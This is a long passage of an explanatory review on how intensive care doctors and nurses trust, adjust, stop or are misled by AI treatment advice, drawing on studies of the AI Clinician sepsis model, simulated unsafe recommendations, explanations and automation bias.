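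The comparison has serious limits. The researchers showed the pairs in a fixed order and changed several features at once, so it is unclear which feature people liked. Six of the 11 participants were nurses. The researchers left nurses out of the sepsis case because its decisions might fall outside their scope of practice, and choosing a fluid may fall outside it too. All the participants worked for one health system, and none was using a deployed version of the tool. Several of the researchers also work on PRECISE, which they acknowledge could bias them towards a favourable view.

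A design that clinicians prefer may also be less effective. Darla and colleagues point out that clinicians may comply more often with a change that takes effect unless they cancel it. Higher compliance would help patients only when the recommendation was right.

### Why nurses want to be able to stop the machine

For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues held seven online focus groups with 38 ICU nurses from two Istanbul hospitals between April and June 2026. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including a robot that helps care for patients and a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation.

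They would accept AI or robots for documentation, reminders, dose calculations, transport and physically demanding work. They would also accept alerts about things they had missed. But several did not want a robot to give drugs, touch patients or enter a room without a nurse. One would not trust AI with children, because a child might not survive even a small mistake.

The nurses wanted to direct the AI because they expected to be held responsible for the result. "We cannot blame AI," one said of a patient harmed by a recommendation nobody had questioned. Another said that nurses question doctors' orders too, so they could hardly follow software without questioning it.

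Clinicians wanted to be able to delay AI support because the software might not identify what was most urgent. One nurse imagined an AI system drawing attention to something less important while a patient with borderline blood pressure or oxygen collapsed. Clinicians also wanted to be able to refuse the system's advice, because the number on the monitor might be wrong or the patient might not look the way the data suggested. A frightened patient could be another reason to keep a robot out of the room.

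A nurse who feels obliged to "check everything" gets little relief from an AI tool, and the nurses whom Bienefeld and colleagues interviewed had complained about this double work. The Istanbul nurses' wishes are easiest to meet for tasks that take much less time to check than to do. Reading a drafted note is usually quicker than writing one, but checking a dose calculation properly can mean doing it again.

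The participants were young, averaging 28, and 92% had rarely or never used AI for ICU problems. They were predicting how they would behave, but nurses who report having used AI have similar worries. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026), 14 Egyptian ICU nurses described tools that helped with alerts, reviewing information and communication, but also raised concerns about trust, overreliance, empathy and training. The researchers relied on the nurses' own accounts of what they had used and did not record product names or logs, so some of the tools may have been quite simple.

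### Do profession and seniority matter?

None of these studies compares doctors' and nurses' trust in AI well. Darla and colleagues surveyed both groups but report only how their wishes differed. Nurses gave priority to interpreting images and predicting deterioration and sepsis, while intensivists preferred help with antibiotics and images, which fits their respective jobs. Only 23 of the 510 people in the multinational survey were not physicians. The Istanbul nurses may sound more protective of human contact partly because researchers asked them about robots at the bedside, while the physician surveys did not ask about them.

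The evidence on seniority is better, and it mostly suggests that junior doctors are more enthusiastic. The difference is clearest in *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Popoff, Cabon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 171 French-speaking physicians about a proposed tool for deciding when to stop continuous dialysis. Among junior doctors and fellows, 82% thought it would be valuable, compared with 62% of senior physicians, though the junior group had only 33 people. In the Dutch survey, experienced intensivists were also less convinced that AI could support them. Theilen and colleagues found that willingness fell with age and experience, but only slightly.

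Giebel and colleagues found almost no effect of age or seniority in Germany, but they had little chance of detecting one because only 7% of their respondents were under 41 and nearly all held leadership posts.

The French survey gives little support to the idea that senior doctors are less keen because they need less help. If seniors are right more often, the same tool has less to offer them and their lower enthusiasm would be reasonable, but juniors and seniors did not differ in how certain they felt when they stopped dialysis.

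In both the German and the multinational surveys, respondents who had used AI before viewed it more favourably. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may be the first to try it. Van der Meijden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians became less excited about a decision support tool after it went live, so familiarity alone may not raise trust.

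## How does AI advice change a treatment decision?

Doctors seldom adopt an AI treatment recommendation in full, and often they keep their own plan. When the advice does change their plan, many take one recommended drug and leave the other, choose a dose between their own and the advised one, or delay part of the treatment until they see how the patient does. Nearly all the evidence concerns fluid and vasopressors in sepsis, and it comes from written cases and simulations, not from the treatment of real patients.

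### The AI Clinician

Much of this research goes back to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states by similarity of vital signs, test results and medical history. In each state the model could choose among 25 actions, which combined five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. The model then used the way past patients had moved between states to calculate which action in each state had the highest expected score.

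On average, the model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a second set of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the model recommended them 30% of the time. The model's policy scored 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

No doctor had used the model, so these scores are estimates of how patients would have fared if their doctors had followed it. The estimates come from weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to match the model's choices. A patient's weight shrinks each time the doctor and model differ, and a three-day record contains up to 18 decisions, one every four hours. The scores can therefore depend heavily on a small share of the patients.

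Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to an odd result in the original paper, where giving no patient fluid or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment by the same method. They argued that the method hardly grades a model on the most difficult patients. If the model departs from what the doctors did for a patient who died, that death barely counts in the model's score but counts fully in the doctors'. They also objected to the four-hour blocks, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one block, and the record then seems to show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure.

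In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained that the no-drug policy scores well because the method judges it only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommends plenty of vasopressor, so they thought the same bias could not be raising its score. The explanation is probably right, but it confirms that the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill patients, and recommending plenty of drugs rules out only the crudest form of that problem.

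The reply made a stronger point about Jeter and colleagues' own version of the model, which had left a patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. They had trained this version on a smaller and sicker group of patients, with one-hour blocks, so its failures are weak evidence about the original.

Rare treatments pose a further difficulty. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises the criticism that their estimated values can be high but noisy. Suppose 15% of patients die whichever of two treatments they get. If only ten patients received one of them, there is about a one in five chance that none of the ten died, and a model that selects the treatment with the best results would then choose it. The AI Clinician excluded the very rarest actions, but by its developers' count, in 237 of the 750 states it still recommended an action that doctors had taken no more than 5% of the time.

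Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. It has still been useful for studying doctors, because it gives specific advice on decisions where nobody can be sure of the right answer.

### Taking part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and showed its advice to 24 ICU clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from the database, the first without AI. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

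Clinicians chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor as the model about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, and 33% of the time when they did not. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference is about two decisions. Agreement is also a poor measure of influence, because clinicians can make the choice the model recommends without seeing its advice.

In the recordings, seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice throughout, although it made some of them less sure of themselves. Two always took at least some of it. Three either deferred to the AI completely or overruled it completely, and tended to defer when they were unsure. The other twelve accepted some aspects of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others, which the researchers call negotiating.

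One negotiator decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another had no strong objection to a small dose of noradrenaline but wanted to give fluid first and start the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. A third was happy to let the AI set the exact volume once they agreed with its general approach, because that was "one less decision" to make. Even among the negotiators, half of the decisions showed no sign of AI influence. Across all 24 clinicians, the AI had no apparent effect on 45 of 72 decisions.

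Some of this resistance came from the way the model worked. It could recommend 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Some also came from ordinary medical practice. Doctors often give fluid, check the patient an hour or two later and then decide what to do next, so a fixed four-hour plan suits them badly. Eleven of the clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. A doctor who postpones the vasopressor may therefore want to see the result of one treatment before starting another, without having any particular doubts about the AI.

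### How far does a dose move?

The clinicians in that study could only start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged, so their choices did not show how much the advice changed a dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 ICU doctors to prescribe exact doses for the next hour. Depending on the case, doctors saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's advice, or that advice with a list of the five measurements that contributed most to it.

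Doctors' prescriptions with the AI's advice differed from those without it by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid per hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute. Adding the explanation made no real difference, with shifts of 85 millilitres and 0.05 micrograms. Seeing other doctors' doses produced shifts of 70 millilitres and 0.04 micrograms, which were not significant.

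These averages count changes in either direction, so two groups of doctors who saw no advice would also differ somewhat. The 70-millilitre difference associated with seeing other doctors' doses was far from significant, which suggests that much of the 90-millilitre difference could be ordinary variation too. The AI probably did affect doses, but by less than 90 millilitres.

Komorowski and colleagues had hoped the AI Clinician would reduce the wide variation in how doctors treat sepsis. In this experiment, doctors' doses became more alike when the advice was lower than their usual dose and more varied when it was higher. This may be partly because doses cannot fall below zero, so doctors who follow low advice end up choosing similar doses.

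A doctor's attitude to AI and years of experience were at most very weakly associated with how closely the doctor's doses matched the AI's. Sivaraman and colleagues also found no pattern by seniority in 2023. Junior doctors may say they are keener on AI support, as several surveys suggest, but these experiments give little reason to think they follow it more.

Comparing groups still does not show how far any one doctor moved. To measure that, researchers have to ask for a decision before the advice and another after it, a method that Shafti, Derks and Kay (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, tested on hundreds of online participants. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used it with 38 doctors in a simulated ICU, and calculated the influence of the advice with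 a formula they credit to Yaniv:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI advises 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.13. The doctor has moved 0.03 of the 0.10 between the planned and advised doses, so the influence score is 0.3. The score is 0 if the doctor keeps the original dose, 1 if the doctor adopts the advised dose, and negative if the doctor moves away from it.

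The influence ratio does not show how much the dose changed. If the AI advises 0.50 and the doctor goes from 0.10 to 0.20, the influence is only 0.25, but the patient gets twice as much of the drug. If the doctor starts at 0.10 again and accepts advice of 0.11, the influence is 1, although the dose has barely changed. When the advice matches the doctor's first plan, the formula divides by zero, so it cannot measure the effect of having a plan confirmed. It also cannot show whether the doctor was right to change the dose.

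Doctors in the simulation changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing AI advice, some of which was deliberately unsafe. They had stated a dose aloud before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Software in a real ICU would often show its advice before the doctor had chosen a dose, so it might influence decisions more.

### A newer model that struggles with complex cases

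In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of model, which they had already used in their work on reasoning cues. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar past cases and groups them by the treatment given over the next four hours. It then recommends the treatment whose patients were least likely to die in hospital. The twelve possible treatments combine four ways of managing fluid with three levels of vasopressor.

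The researchers first compared the model's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients whose records it had not trained on. Overall, the model did better by 2.97 points (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale where survival counts for 15 points and death for −15. It agreed with the doctors on fluid 68% of the time and on vasopressors 91%.

The model's advantage over the doctors disappeared in two groups of complex patients. It scored 1.43 points below the doctors when the plausible treatments were very different, and 2.98 points below when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in both groups the model performed significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did with other patients. Severity alone did not have this effect. Among patients with the most severe organ failure, the model's estimated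 advantage was 2.37 points, close to the overall figure, though too uncertain to rule out zero.

The model's method may partly explain this. Dividing a hundred similar patients among twelve plans leaves an average of about eight per plan, and the patients are spread more thinly when doctors disagree about treatment. The plan with the fewest deaths may then have come out best by chance, as with the AI Clinician's rare actions. The model can also treat a sign of recovery as a cause of it. One sample screen recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors because similar patients treated that way were least likely to die, but doctors wean patients who are already getting better.

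These scores also come from weighted importance sampling, the method at issue in the dispute over the AI Clinician. The comparison between simple and complex cases is probably more reliable than the overall advantage because it uses the same method for both groups, but bias could still differ between them.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

If AI advice is worst where doctors most need help, it matters whether they can still use it. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this in late 2025 with 228 US critical care physicians. The study used six complex cases, including Heather Thompson's. Each physician decided on treatment for at least four of them and saw AI advice on all but one of the cases they took.

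The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice. The first recommended a single treatment. The second listed two or three options to consider, chosen because they had the lowest estimated risk of death. The third listed one to three options to avoid because they had the highest estimated risk. The researchers expected the two lists to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning and so protect them from poor advice.

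Before the experiment, five experienced intensivists rated every possible treatment for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
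| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when given a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But no form of advice was significantly better than no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its advantage over no advice was even smaller on the full seven-point ratings, which the researchers had originally planned to analyse.

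Physicians who received AI advice scored 56.3%, well above the model's 31.8%, so they did not simply follow poor advice. To judge whether the advice helped, their score should be compared with the 47.1% for physicians without advice, and that nine-point difference could be due to chance. The 31.8% is also based on only six recommendations, and suggests that the model picked an optimal treatment in about two of them.

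The ratings reflect the considered opinion of five experts rather than patient survival. The experts initially disagreed by more than three points on some treatments and had to discuss 28 of the 88 ratings. In at least one case, even the best treatment scored only 5. If an AI found a treatment that was better than experts realise, as the AI Clinician was originally meant to do, that treatment would count as a mistake by this standard. A retrospective score can err the other way, by favouring a plan that would harm patients.

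All six cases were complex, so the experiment also doesn't show which form of advice works best for routine patients. The model appears more accurate for these patients, and a doctor who adjusted its recommendation might well make it worse.

### Moving towards the advice without adopting it

Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation worked relatively well because of advice adaptation, in which a doctor moves a plan towards the AI's advice without adopting it in full. To look for this, they placed the possible treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor. They called a decision adjacent if it matched the recommendation for either fluid or vasopressor and was one step away on the other.

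Suppose the AI recommended one vasopressor and no more fluid for Heather Thompson. The grid would look like this:

| | Diuretic, to remove fluid | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |
| **One vasopressor** | Adjacent | Recommended | Adjacent | Other |
| **Several vasopressors** | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |

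A doctor who had planned to give a patient up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor might see the AI's advice and decide to add one vasopressor. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would count this as a rejection, although the advice had changed the treatment.

In the experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, so physicians showed some overreliance. But the choice of treatments adjacent to the recommended one did depend on the quality of the advice, falling from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good and rising from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise was not significant on its own. When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than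 those further away.

The case of Margaret Kim, a 63-year-old with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, shows how AI advice could help. When physicians saw a single recommendation, the share who chose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she did not respond rose by 24 percentage points. The model could not have recommended that plan because none of its twelve options depended on the patient's response.

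Physicians who saw a list of treatments to consider chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without advice, and they seemed no less likely to follow the list when its advice was poor. One found it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Lists of treatments to avoid had little effect, mainly because few physicians would have chosen those treatments anyway. But when a list wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

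The researchers suggest that a single recommendation is simple enough to let doctors think about the patient again. One physician reported spending more time on the case because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". But only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it.

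The evidence for adaptation is indirect. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and they did not ask physicians for a plan before showing the advice. They could therefore compare how often each group chose a treatment, but could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. A third of the decisions made without advice were also adjacent to what the AI would have recommended, so a physician who saw the advice and chose an adjacent treatment may have ignored the AI completely. Asking physicians for a plan first, as Festor and colleagues did, would distinguish adaptation from ignoring the advice.

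The benefit may also depend on which cases the researchers chose. When the AI's recommendation was poor, the best treatment often happened to be next to it on the grid, so a doctor who moved part of the way towards the recommendation could easily end up choosing the best treatment. But if the best treatment for Heather Thompson were a diuretic and no vasopressor, a doctor who added a vasopressor to the planned litre of fluid would have moved towards the AI's advice and further from the best treatment.

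## Do doctors notice unsafe advice, and do explanations help?

Intensive care doctors stop most AI recommendations that would plainly endanger a patient, but errors that look reasonable are much harder to catch. Developers often add explanations of why the system produced its output, hoping to help doctors see when the advice is wrong. So far, explanations have seldom had that effect. The evidence on dangerous doses comes from a simulated ICU, while most of the evidence on plausible errors comes from other specialties.

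### Dangerous doses in a simulated ICU

Festor and colleagues designed their simulation at Imperial College London mainly to find out whether doctors would stop unsafe AI advice. Each of the 38 ICU doctors saw six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation on a screen, and could then change the doses or ask for a senior opinion. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. A doctor who preferred a slightly lower dose could therefore disagree with the AI and still let its recommendation go ahead.

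The researchers invented all of these recommendations, without using an AI. Each doctor saw six, two of which were unsafe because they advised far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

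Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for senior help. A senior would probably have stopped these recommendations, but the abstract's 29% for safe advice leaves out requests for help, so the two figures are not comparable. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting those requests would put the figure for safe advice somewhere between 36% and 65%.

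Junior doctors stopped unsafe advice about as often as seniors (79% versus 83%) but asked for a second opinion much more often (70% versus 28%). Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when they can get senior advice. This would matter most at night, when a junior may be the only doctor on the unit.

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to talk the doctor out of stopping the AI. Two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, gave in and let the recommendation through. The abstract says the nurse persuaded doctors to change their dose, but the nurse was arguing about whether to stop the AI. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 18%. A trusted colleague might also be more persuasive than a researcher with a script.

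Doctors can stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. They changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, although the effects of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly when measured by the influence formula. A doctor who would never give the advised dose may still give more than originally planned. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably limit the harm.

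The simulation was probably an easy test. The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses they tested may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice.

### What these rates would mean for 1,000 recommendations

Suppose that an ICU's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and that doctors stop the same proportions as in the simulation:

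| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsafe recommendations | 8 | 2 |
| 990 safe recommendations | 287 | 703 |

The doctors would prevent most of the unsafe treatment, but they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one.

The 1% is an assumption. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. At that rate, about 277 of every 470 stops would be justified, compared with 8 of 295 in the table. If doctors remain equally good at telling safe advice from unsafe, then the fewer errors a tool makes, the more safe recommendations they will stop for each unsafe one they catch.

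The stopping rates would probably change too. The doctors had good reason to stay alert because every third case came with unsafe advice. After hundreds of sound recommendations, they might check less carefully, stopping fewer safe recommendations but missing more than two of the ten unsafe ones.

How much the 287 unnecessary stops matter depends on what the doctors do instead. Doctors in the simulation chose widely varying doses for the same patient before seeing any advice, so many who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another acceptable dose. In that case, the stops would waste little more than time. But if the model chose doses better than the doctors, as its developers hope, each unnecessary stop would lose some of the benefit of its advice.

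### Where the doctors looked

The simulation also tested explanations. The screen showed four of them beside each recommendation:

- how much better the model rated its choice than the alternatives
- how the advised doses would change the patient's predicted risk of death
- which five measurements counted most
- which three past cases had most influenced the model

In theory, explanations protect patients because a doctor who reads the explanation for an unsafe recommendation will notice that it is flawed or does not justify the advice, and will then reject the advice. If doctors work this way, they should read explanations more closely when a recommendation seems wrong.

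Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, compared where doctors looked when AI advice was safe and when it was unsafe, using data from the 19 doctors whose eye movements the tracking glasses recorded reliably. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which was not a significant difference. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe, though they could have done so to work out what was wrong.

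This is weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations. Attention to the explanations rose by 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen, and the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. They also used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so even a doctor who read them closely would have found nothing in them specific to the unsafe advice.

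The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at each one. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4, yet looked at them more than any other explanation relative to the space they took up. The past cases were mostly text, so they probably took longer to read. High ratings and long viewing times are not good evidence that an explanation affected a decision.

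### Explanations that pointed to the fault

An older experiment better tests whether explanations help clinicians notice AI errors, although it was outside intensive care. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

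The researchers trained some of the AI models to be biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of these models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. With the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

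| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray.

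These results count against heatmaps more than against explanations in general. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but the clinician still has to recognize that bone density is no sign of pneumonia and that the prediction is therefore worthless. Even with sound models, heatmaps may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when a visual explanation was added. The increase from adding the explanation was not significant.

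### The case for written explanations

Language models can give their reasons in words, which may make them easier to check. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

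In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning than when they saw only its diagnosis. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. The reasoning was much safer than a list of five possible diagnoses, with which radiologists accepted the wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

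Some of the benefit came from better advice, as GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although this excluded cases where AI advice could make the most difference.

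The reasoning also seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. They followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. This helps if the model is usually right, but a persuasive explanation can do harm when the model is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite online experiments by Shafti, Derks and Kay, in which explanations increased the influence of AI advice but the quality of the explanations seemed to make no difference. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was good.

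Other evidence is also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But it also links very reassuring explanations to overreliance. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a language model writes down may not be how it reached its answer, so sound reasoning does not guarantee a sound diagnosis.

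The best argument for explanations is that they can give a doctor something to check. Suppose the AI recommends more noradrenaline for Heather Thompson and cites a very low blood pressure. Her doctor can look at the monitor and find that the reading came from a faulty sensor. An explanation that gives only the model's estimate of her chance of survival would help much less, because the doctor can't check it at the bedside.

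### Trained doctors and plausible errors

The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026) found that another possible safeguard, training doctors to be critical of AI, is not enough. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

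Physicians who received erroneous recommendations in half their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the remaining cases, the loss in the affected cases would be about 28 points. Physicians who received the erroneous recommendations made the correct first-choice diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

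The comparison group received correct advice, so part of this gap is the benefit the other physicians missed. The trial cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians worse than they would have been with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues did measure accuracy without AI, and found that clinicians were much less accurate with biased advice. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial also cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

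An extreme dose is easier to catch than a plausible error because it falls outside the range that doctors would consider, so they can see that it is wrong without knowing the best dose. Before seeing any advice, the doctors in the eye-tracking study chose vasopressor doses that differed from the group average by a mean of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Their final doses differed from the safe advice by about the same amount, but from the unsafe advice by 0.30.

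A plausible error by the AI looks like ordinary disagreement between doctors. If a patient's lungs are starting to fill with fluid, advice to give another half-litre may be wrong, but a competent colleague might suggest it too. To catch the error, the doctor has to reassess the patient, which is the work the AI was supposed to help with. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to check.

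Plausible errors can mislead even very experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using a standard set of categories, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A wrong category does not look alarming, because radiologists use all the categories in their normal work.

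The closest ICU evidence is the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which poor recommendations influenced physicians about as much as good ones. The 83% from the Imperial simulation is therefore probably too high for the errors a reasonably good model would make.

### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

If doctors struggle to spot plausible errors, the software could hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, again using cases of acute respiratory failure from outside intensive care. The clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% when they saw wrong predictions. Another group saw, instead of each wrong prediction, a message that the model deferred to them. Their accuracy was 55%,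 which was not significantly lower than without AI.

However, hiding predictions made clinicians more likely to fail to give a treatment the patient needed (42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI). The message meant only that the AI was giving no opinion, and every clinician in this group had confirmed that they understood it. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The AI's visible predictions may also have drawn clinicians' attention to other diagnoses.

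Even this was close to a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Software in a hospital would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would still show some of the wrong ones.

The software can also show all its advice and mark what needs checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this approach with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy score and traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based the score and traffic light on the average from three different language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher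 for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A red light shows a doctor which recommendation to check, so the doctor doesn't have to interpret the model's reasoning. But it works only if the other models can detect the error, and they may be better at detecting mistakes that researchers have inserted than mistakes they would make themselves. For a decision such as Heather Thompson's, on which experts disagree, three models might give a green light to a poor treatment because all were trained on similar records and guidelines.

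## What goes wrong when a team has little time?

Clinicians in an emergency often settle on a plan before any AI advice appears, and then seldom change it. Advice that arrives earlier can have more influence, but people in a hurry may follow it without checking it enough. Stopping to check may delay treatment. Most of the evidence comes from trauma care, simulations and online experiments, some with members of the public, and little comes from real ICU emergencies.

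### Recognising a pattern and testing one plan

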